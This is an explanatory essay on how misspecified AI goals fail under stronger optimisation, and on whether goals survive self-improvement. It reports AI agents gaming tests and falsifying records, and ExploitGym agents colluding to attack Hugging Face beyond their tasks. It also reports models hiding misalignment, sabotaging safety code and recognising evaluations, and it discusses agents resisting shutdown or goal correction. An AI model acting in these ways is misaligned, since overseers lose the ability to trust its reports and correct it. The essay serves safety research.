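Suppose an employer gives 1,000 applicants a test, and ten of them have bought the answers. If the employer interviews the top half, at most 2% of the interviewees are cheats, and the test has been useful. If it hires only the ten highest scorers, all ten may be cheats. The test is equally flawed both times, but the flaw matters far more when the employer is more selective.

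Selecting harder doesn't always backfire. If nobody had bought the answers, the employer could safely have hired the top ten. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often a measure is extremely wrong with how often outcomes are extremely good. If extremely good outcomes are more common, pushing for a higher score keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, a higher score stops indicating a better outcome, and eventually pushing for higher scores makes outcomes worse.

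### The railway example

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. A train that turns loses time, and if both turn, they crash. The system's scores match people's values for every outcome except the crash.

| Outcome | Value to people | System's score |
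|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 |

How much this one mistake matters depends on the system's optimising power, *k*. In one version of the model, the probability of each outcome is proportional to:

*starting probability × e^(k × score)*

When *k* is zero, the system has no influence, so the starting probabilities do not change. As *k* grows, probability moves towards the outcomes with the highest scores. Suppose the crash starts at 1% and the other three outcomes at 33% each.

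| Optimising power *k* | Chance of a crash | System's average score | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The system's score rises in every row, but the value to people peaks when *k* is about 9 and then collapses. At first, extra power mostly prevents delays, and the system scores delays correctly. Once delays are rare, almost the only way left to raise the score is to replace a good outcome scored 0.9 with a crash scored 1.0.

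Making the crash rarer at the start helps less than one might expect. With a starting probability of 1%, the crash becomes the most likely outcome when *k* reaches about 35. With a starting probability of one in a million, it does so at about 127. A crash that starts out 10,000 times rarer therefore becomes the most likely outcome with less than four times as much power. The rarer crash would also be hard to spot in advance. At a *k* of 35 it would happen about once in 10,000 runs, so a developer could easily run a thousand tests without seeing it.

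Nobody has measured *k* for a real system, so these figures are only illustrative. The danger comes from a bad outcome having the *highest* score, not from the size of the scoring error. If the system scored the crash at 0.8, that score would still be badly wrong, but enough power would eliminate crashes because another outcome scores 0.9.

### How accurate a goal would have to be

Cross and colleagues imagine developers who test how often a system's scores differ from people's values, and release the system if the rate is low enough. They call a goal *catastrophic* if enough optimising power would push the average value to people to the worst possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimising. They ask how strict the test must be to keep out every catastrophic goal.

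The first result is for a world with a finite number of outcomes, where values run from 0 to 1 and people don't consider any outcome perfect. Unless people value every outcome equally, a catastrophic goal can pass any test that allows even one disagreement, by giving the worst outcome a perfect score. In the railway example, one mistake in four was enough. A junction with 20 switches has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible settings, and the developers would have to be sure the system had scored every one correctly.

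The second result allows people to consider some outcomes perfect. If they assign at least three different values, and *n* of the *N* outcomes are perfect, a catastrophic goal can pass only when the permitted rate of disagreement is at least:

*(n + 1) / N*

A catastrophic goal now has to score every perfect outcome wrongly, as well as the worst one. If people gave 1.0 to both trains going straight, a catastrophic goal would have to score two of the four outcomes wrongly. If 30 outcomes out of 100 were perfect, a test could allow 30 mistakes and still exclude every catastrophic goal. So people are safer if they are easy to please. But a system that gave a crash and a perfect outcome the same top score might still cause the crash.

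Cross and colleagues prove that no test of this kind is strict enough when outcomes vary continuously, as the positions of atoms do. They start with a score that matches people's true values, then add a very thin spike at the outcome people like least. If testers draw their cases from a continuous range, the spike can always be made thin enough that they almost never find it. A sufficiently powerful system would still find it and pursue that outcome.

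These proofs show that harmful goals exist but not that they are likely, as Cross and colleagues admit. They call the spiked goal "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they would need to know which goals training tends to produce. There is evidence that neural networks favour simple functions, but the answer would depend on how one measures simplicity. Yudkowsky's argument about smiling faces also left open how likely harmful goals are.

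### When the goal leaves something out

A stronger claim would be that *every* goal that omits something people care about eventually does harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies such goals. In its example, a service recommends content to its users. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure.

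Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose none of the amounts can fall below zero, and the service starts with plenty of well-being but little revenue.

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Designers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Highest total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
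| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers would be pleased if the system stopped at the second row, where it has gained a lot of revenue for a small loss of well-being. But its score can still rise, so it keeps taking attention away from diversity and well-being until neither has any left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens to everything the goal omits, if the system settles on a final state, because if any of an omitted quantity remained, the system could give up a little of it to get more of something the goal includes.

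That alone doesn't show that people end up worse off, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, an incomplete goal will eventually leave people below any given level of value, however terrible, if the omitted quantity can fall far enough.

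The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because the omitted quantity may not be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. If the recommendation service had started with 3 of everything, a total of 12, even the last row of the table would be an improvement. They are too strong because they exclude any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though a goal can still do harm in such cases.

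Neth proposes a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*. It requires that something the goal omits is above its minimum today, and that every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. When both hold, optimising the incomplete goal eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The recommendation service meets this condition because it starts with a total of 18, and no possible combination without any well-being has a total above about 17.3.

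This condition is easy to believe about the real world. Few people would accept a world without friendship, for example, in return for any amount of wealth. But Neth stresses that his result is about the long run and doesn't indicate how soon the harm would begin. A system might improve people's lives for decades before harming them, or make their lives worse immediately.

### When the goal has the wrong balance

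Neth also criticizes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for considering only goals that leave something out. A goal might include everything people care about but get the relative importance of those things wrong, an error that *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls misweighting.

Cross and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and whose goal includes both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy expensive ingredients for a few excellent meals or cheap ones for many poor meals. If it puts enough weight on the number of meals, it gives up customer satisfaction completely, even though it is part of the goal.

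The general result depends on the *efficient* options, those in which one thing people value can't be improved without giving up some of another. If the range of possible states is bounded, then for any efficient option people would hate, some goal of this kind will lead a powerful enough system to it. No such goal can do much damage if people would be fairly happy with every efficient option. Listing everything that matters therefore helps, because the system won't waste resources, but it may not be enough.

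A small error in the relative size of rewards can also have a large effect when a system collects them repeatedly. Someone who cared slightly too much about saving money, for example, might never take the holiday they were saving for. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that gives some credit for a means to an end as well as for the end itself. In its main example, a system that stays at the means earns a twentieth of the reward for the end at every step. If it goes on to the end, it gets the full reward once and then has to wait a very long time to earn more. Suppose the full reward is 1,000 and each trip to the end takes 1,000 steps. The system would earn 1 per step by pursuing the end and 50 per step by staying at the means, so it would never leave.

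### How much a designer would have to specify

Perhaps designers could avoid these problems by supplying more information about what people want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information would be enough. They study *consequentialist* goals, which depend only on outcomes, not on how the system brings them about.

They define a catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected result of behaviour that contains no information about the world or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world much as it was. The *primordial value* is the best expected result of a highly capable system whose goal contains no information about what people want. A superintelligent robot with a random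 goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold. Designers can set this threshold as high as the contemporary value, but it must exceed the primordial value by at least half a standard deviation. At the highest setting, any result worse than leaving the AI switched off is catastrophic, so this definition is much broader than existential catastrophe.

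For a fixed goal to keep a highly capable system above the threshold, Marklund and colleagues prove that:

*information in the goal ≥ (1 / attainability) × D*

*Attainability* is the average chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the highest such chance. *D* depends on how far the threshold is above the primordial baseline, and grows roughly in line with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The two factors are multiplied because the designers write the goal before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible, so the system needs other safe outcomes on its list in case it can't reach the first.

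Marklund and colleagues also consider a simple case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and designers want at least an even chance of a safe result. *D* is then about 9 bits, so the goal must contain at least 9 million bits (about 1.1 megabytes) of information about what people want.

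They think a realistic goal would need far more than this. One of their examples is an AI that maintains software for an energy company. An outcome is everything the AI will observe in the future, including requests, data and logs, and they suggest specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. There are perhaps millions or billions of outcomes to specify, so the total would be impractically large.

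That estimate is open to question. Describing one exact outcome may take terabytes, but identifying some safe outcome takes much less if many are safe. By Marklund and colleagues' own formula, the information needed depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough. Whether the total is prohibitive therefore depends on that rarity and on how hard it is to bring about any particular safe outcome, and nobody has measured either.

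The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is unrealistic, because someone who hates one blackout will probably hate a similar one the next day. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which designers can group together outcomes that have the same value. The system then has to learn only one value per group, but learning one group's value still reveals nothing about another's.

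Their argument that grouping outcomes wouldn't help much adds the assumption that a system that can bring about one outcome in a group can bring about all of them. In practice, a system that can't produce one exact set of logs might easily produce one of a billion similar sets. Both versions of the theorem also assume that people's preferences are unrelated to what is possible, although people have spent centuries arranging the world so they can get things they want.

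In the energy company example, a system might exploit a flawed goal. Suppose the AI has to reduce the number of power cuts and keep passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. The AI could loosen the limits and alter the simulator so that the software still passed. It would score very well while making a disastrous blackout more likely. Designers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

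### Why a limited system can be both safe and useful

On this view, the danger comes from competence. An AI that took random actions at the energy company would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. A somewhat more capable system might do useful work but be unable to find the worst flaws in its goal.

Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, called Goldilocks' Law. They start with the behaviours that do best when a system has no information about the world, and let the system move a limited distance from these towards behaviours its goal scores more highly. Even if the designers can supply very little information, some combination of goal and limit makes the system do better than the contemporary value. The proof requires a finite number of behaviours and outcomes, and some chance that a few of the starting behaviours are really better than others.

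The railway example follows the same pattern. When *k* is about 9, the system prevents most of the delays and rarely causes a crash, so it does better than a system with no power and much better than one with a *k* of 50. Designers could get these benefits without correcting the mistake in the system's goal.

The theorem proves that a suitable limit exists, but it doesn't show how to find it or guarantee that the improvement will be large. In the railway example, the best level of power depends on how likely the crash was to begin with, and designers who didn't know about the mistake would have no reason to ask. They might notice crashes becoming more common, but the average result would keep improving until *k* had already reached its best level.

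Developers already limit optimisation. When they train a language model on rewards, they often penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with, and they may stop training early. Cross and colleagues suggest a design called a quantilizer, which picks from a range of good actions instead of always taking the best. All of these limits can also prevent a system from finding a cure that no person would have thought of, which gives a developer with competitors a reason to loosen them.

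### Which assumptions real systems meet

The proofs about omitted values and about information both concern a system that pursues a fixed goal indefinitely, but today's developers constantly revise what they train their systems to do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such revision can help a great deal. In their model, people can keep benefiting if they regularly change the goal to focus on whatever currently matters most, provided the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

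Neth points out that this requires people to measure things they were using a proxy to avoid measuring. He suggests a less demanding approach, in which people stop the system when life starts to get worse and try a new proxy. People can often tell whether life is getting better or worse even if they can't say by how much. This should work for the recommendation service, where the total declines gradually, but not for a train crash, because the trains would have collided before anyone noticed that things were worse.

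Self-improvement makes the goal harder to revise, because a system that becomes more capable every week leaves people less time to notice a problem. The system may also resist having its goal changed, as Yudkowsky argued.

Real systems only partly meet the assumption of *outcome-only scoring*. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and Marklund and colleagues classify goals that reward imitation as *deontological*, meaning that the score depends on the actions themselves. Developers then often add training that rewards results, such as code that passes its tests. This training, rather than imitation, could produce abilities beyond those of people, because a developer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. The theory fits better as developers rely more on such rewards.

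Marklund and colleagues claim in their abstract that their results apply to any goal that modern AI development produces. But they concede in their conclusion that developers usually stop training a model before releasing it, and that the released model isn't explicitly optimising anything, though it might still behave as if it were. They leave it to future research to establish when such a model is safe, so the theorem doesn't yet cover most of the AI that people use.

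The assumption furthest from current practice is *near-perfect optimisation*. The theorem about information assumes that a system knows exactly how the world works and always finds the best way to raise its score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that trained systems don't exactly achieve even the objective that developers trained them on. A system that often misses its best option may never reach the outcome where its goal fails worst. This offers some reassurance about today's models, but less as models improve.

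The models also keep the goal equally flawed as optimising power increases. In reality, developers might use a more capable AI to find mistakes in the goal, and the AI would probably understand what people want better than its predecessors did. The outcome then depends on whether designers remove the worst mistakes before the system can exploit them. Cross and colleagues mention recursive self-improvement as one way that *k* could grow. If a system improves itself without anyone revising its goal, the goal's success in an earlier version is weak evidence that it is still safe.

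## What today's systems show about badly specified goals

Two sets of experiments in 2022 tested what happens when a system pursues a flawed goal harder. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* put agents in four simulated environments with deliberately flawed rewards, and varied the size of their networks, their training time, how finely they could control their actions and how clearly they could observe. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse by the designers' real standard, and in some cases the real result dropped sharply once agents passed a certain level of ability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a language model, the judge, in place of human raters. A second model learned to predict the judge's ratings, and a third, with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), learned to write answers that the second rated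 highly. As the third model moved further from its starting point, the judge's ratings of its answers rose and then fell, much as the value to people did in the railway example. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), other researchers later found the same rise and fall in training methods that don't use a separate model to predict ratings.

### Whether more capable models cheat more

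Many newer studies compare models that companies have already trained, and they often find that stronger models cheat less on the same tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) has AI agents write software from a specification. The agents can work towards one set of tests, while a second set stays hidden. If an agent passed 95% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the gap of 25 percentage points would be a sign of reward hacking. Weak and strong models all passed almost all the visible tests. The stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but even the strongest had some gap. A gap doesn't always mean cheating, since a weak model might pass the visible tests honestly and be unable to write the rest of the software.

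*EvilGenie* (2025) compared how often models cheated on programming problems with how many they solved. Cheating was far more common on nine problems with ambiguous instructions than on 145 clear ones. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 went against this pattern on the ambiguous problems. *EvilGenie* found no significant trend over time and can't rule out that cheating has moved to harder tasks.

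*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text games in which researchers could verify whether a model had cheated. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. Models that could remember earlier games tended to cheat again after cheating once.

A model also has to be capable enough to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models that had learned to cheat did so less often on a difficult set of programming problems than on an easier one, because the cheating was harder to carry out. On the difficult set, the three models that cheated most did so in 10% to 14% of the answers that passed the visible tests.

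On most benchmarks, an honest answer can get full marks, so a better model can stop cheating without lowering its score. In the railway example, crashing earned the highest score, so more optimising power made things worse. The recent studies don't refute that theory, because they mostly use tasks on which a model can get the best score honestly. But developers who haven't noticed a flaw in their goal can't tell whether the best score can be earned honestly. People also give better models harder work, so models that cheat less on old problems may not cheat less in use.

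Making models larger doesn't by itself eliminate reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models of different sizes trained to answer questions about images, using two reward designs. Larger models hacked less, and so did models trained with the better reward. Even with the better reward and clean training data, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

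When the proxy is a model, a larger one may be no harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, which score answers during training in place of a person, ranging from 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. Each model had to score a good answer and one that exploited a weakness. On average, the models scored the good answer higher between 68% and 84% of the time. But when the trick was to remove expressions of doubt, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. The largest model did worse on most kinds of trick than two models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

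### When cheating hides how capable a model is

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had helped train a smaller one. METR uses a *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

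| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which made the second estimate very uncertain. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest and far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR instead relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

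Developers use software tests to decide how much freedom to give a model, so cheating on them matters even though nobody was hurt. Cheating can make a model look much more capable than it is. But if testers count every cheat as a failure, they can underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the task honestly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, using GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records with OpenAI's permission and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning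 and collaboration*.

ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that nobody could complete, so those agents could pass them only by cheating. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers that the scoring program required. However, they expected the program to check how they had obtained the answers too, and they put much of their effort into getting round that check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

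As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. They cheated more ambitiously because they expected a stricter test, which is the obvious remedy for reward hacking. The check might have worked if the tasks had been possible, since an agent could then have passed by doing what the designers wanted.

Working together gave the agents more optimising power than any of them had alone. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some risked failing their own tasks to find information useful to the others. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

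The conclusion about the agents' motive is based on what they wrote to one another and in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records, so they left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. They can say more about what the agents they studied were trying to do than about exactly how often each kind of behaviour occurred.

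### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on one task may cheat on others, as the small models in *Countdown-Code* did. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests why this could happen easily. In its experiments, models answered mathematics questions and another AI judged the answers. The models learned to exploit the judge faster when researchers trained them on only a fifth of the questions. The paper's explanation is that each question needs different mathematics, but the judge may make the same mistakes on all of them. So even a few questions with flawed scores could teach a model a trick that works on many more.

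Anthropic published a more worrying result in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

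Standard safety training on ordinary conversations improved the model's behaviour in conversation, but much of its misconduct remained when it acted as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated almost every time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. They think this works because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with misbehaving in general.

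The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to broader misconduct, but not how often it does. The researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work, whereas developers normally try to remove such tasks.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model did poorly on tests of following instructions, wasn't honest with testers about what it had done, and used outside tools and services without asking permission. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

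Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. These gains may have been the other side of that trade-off. Jain said it was difficult to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. Training that rewards only finished tasks doesn't distinguish between a missing file and a missing permission, since both can keep an agent from finishing.

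This looks like misconduct getting worse with capability, but OpenAI hadn't yet identified the cause when it shelved the model. OpenAI reported that its previous release, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, though it was also more capable. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor. Across these three models, behaviour first improved and then got worse, while capability rose throughout.

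### Reasons to think the present risk is low

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little damage. Even Marklund and colleagues, who warn of catastrophe, say that the examples researchers have collected typically involve "benign but unintended behavior". Developers have also caught serious problems in time to act on them. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from public release. Anthropic found that misconfigured evaluations had let its models break into outside systems. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further case as serious as the four it already knew about (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

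Some newer models also behave better in tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on an audit of thousands of simulated situations. It was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits or do things that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had also added impossible tasks to its tests, the kind of task that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

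"Low" still allows for some misbehavior. The system card refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which argues that the known misalignment in its models has low expected harm and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment. Someone could accept all of this and still expect the model to cheat on a badly designed test. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models' abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The 2022 experiments found such sudden changes in much simpler systems.

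Good test results are weaker evidence if a model can tell it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that some of Anthropic's models recognised tests and changed their behaviour. Anthropic said this may happen more often than its researchers can detect. A model that behaves well in a simulation may therefore be aligned, or it may have recognised the simulation.

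METR was somewhat reassured by how visible GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was. The model sometimes cheated and hid what it had done, but OpenAI noticed and told METR. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. It partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

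The same reasoning makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR said it could become *more* worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported an incident in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. A parent who punishes a boy every time she catches him cheating may teach him to be honest or just to avoid getting caught. The improvement in Claude Opus 5.5 is good evidence of better alignment only if Anthropic can rule out the possibility that the model has become better at hiding misalignment. METR thinks outsiders can't check this with ordinary tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

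Outside reviewers have had limited access to the evidence behind these ratings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi summarizes METR's position: it doubts the report's methodology but agrees that the risk is low.

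### What people were still doing

None of these systems was improving itself without people. METR didn't think GPT-5.6 Sol could automate AI research, and Anthropic's system card says Claude Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. Employees set the tasks, reviewed the records and decided what to change in the next round of training. The fact that most cases were minor is therefore weak evidence about a system whose successors appear faster than people can examine them.

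The worst cases don't show that a self-improving system would be catastrophic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass one test, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. No agent used what it had learned to design a more capable successor. Researchers would need to measure whether and how a tendency to exploit flawed scores changes over several rounds of self-improvement, which they can't do by experimenting on models that people train and test between rounds.

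People may already be doing a smaller share of this work. Claude Opus 5.5's system card says that Anthropic's internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, mostly due to AI, is close to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

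## Whether a system's goals survive its own improvements

If an AI system built its successors without people examining each one, even a perfect goal would protect people only as long as every successor kept it. *Goal preservation* means that a successor pursues the same goal as the system that made it. A system might not try to preserve its goal, or might not be able to check whether a successor shares it. People could put a *gate* between rounds of improvement, a test or reviewer that decides whether to accept a proposed change, but the gate might also miss a change in the goal.

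### Why most goals give a reason to keep them

Someone raising money for a hospital wouldn't take a pill that made them want to spend it on cars, because the hospital would then get less. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems would likewise protect almost any goal they had, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still work towards it. He calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

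The goal itself can be harmless. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) uses the example of a robot that wants only to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Even without a fear of death, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because it would win fewer chess games if someone made it prefer draughts.

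If the designers got the goal right, this tendency to preserve goals spares them much of the work of keeping the goal in later systems, since each system will try to pass it on. The tendency also entrenches a mistaken goal, as Yudkowsky warned.

### Which goal the system uses to judge the future

Omohundro's argument assumes that a system judges the future by the goal it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens if it doesn't. Its example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. The AI discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move. The command replaces its goal with one that gives the maximum reward whatever happens.

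Suppose the AI wins 60% of its games now but would win only 10% after the change, because it would no longer care which moves it made. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of doing so.

| How the AI judges the change | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have later | 0.6 | 1.0 | Changes its goal |
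| By its present goal, ignoring the effect on its later moves | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| By its present goal, including the effect on its later moves | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues call these three agents hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. The hedonistic agent wants the change. The ignorant one doesn't realise that the change matters, so it might ruin itself by accident. They prove that if the first version of the realistic agent always makes the best choices, every later version will serve the original goal equally well.

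Everitt and colleagues admit that part of their result is nearly true by definition, because they measure success by the original goal. The result is still useful to designers because it shows that an agent must foresee what a change would do to its later behaviour and judge that behaviour by its present goal. They warn that an agent built to maximise its reward at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, may not judge its later behaviour this way.

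A realistic agent can still go wrong. It wouldn't alter its own goal, but it might alter the chess program to report wins. It would also resist its designers if they tried to correct a mistake in the goal, which is one reason researchers want corrigible systems. An agent meant to learn gradually what people want has a further problem. If each lesson changes its goal, then tomorrow's lesson will make things worse as judged by today's goal, so the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning.

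An agent can sometimes achieve a goal better by giving it up. Suppose someone threatens to melt every paperclip in the world unless an AI that values paperclips hands over its factory. If the AI could visibly stop valuing them, the threat would be pointless, and more paperclips might survive. Everitt and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases because it assumes that the outside world doesn't react to changes inside the agent.

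### When the system makes small mistakes

The theorem also requires an agent that always makes the best possible choice, which no real system does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent is only nearly perfect. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at every step and values each later step a little less than the one before. At the start, its choices cost it at most a small amount, *ε*, of the total value it expects. If it can modify itself, the most it can be losing by step *t* is:

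*min [ ε / γ^(t − 1), 1 / (1 − γ) ]*

Here *γ* is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to each step compared with the one before. The second term is the most the agent could earn, so losing that much means losing everything.

Suppose *ε* is 0.01 and *γ* is 0.9, so the most the agent could earn is 10. The possible loss is about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44 and the full 10 after 66. A single change that looks harmless can cause the full loss. If the change would ruin everything 66 steps later, the agent discounts the loss of 10 to less than 0.01, which is within its margin of error. An agent that valued the future more would decline more slowly. With a *γ* of 0.99 and the same *ε*, losing everything would take more than 900 steps.

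Other flaws don't grow this way. Tětek and colleagues find that an agent with a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor doesn't get worse over time, as long as it optimises perfectly. An agent with a slightly wrong goal preserves that goal and keeps losing the same small amount. With the same figures as before, an agent whose goal is wrong by at most 0.01 in any situation loses at most 0.2 out of 10.

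This guarantee is limited because "slightly wrong" means slightly wrong in every situation. The system at the railway junction misjudged only the crash, but so badly that the guarantee would be worthless there.

The exponential decline is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say not every such agent would do this badly. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. But their result means we can't assume that an almost perfectly rational system will almost perfectly preserve its goal.

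### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

An AI that wants to preserve its goal might decide not to build a successor. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that made it for the same reasons it would threaten people. The maker can't be sure that its successor will share its goal, and the successor may be too powerful to stop.

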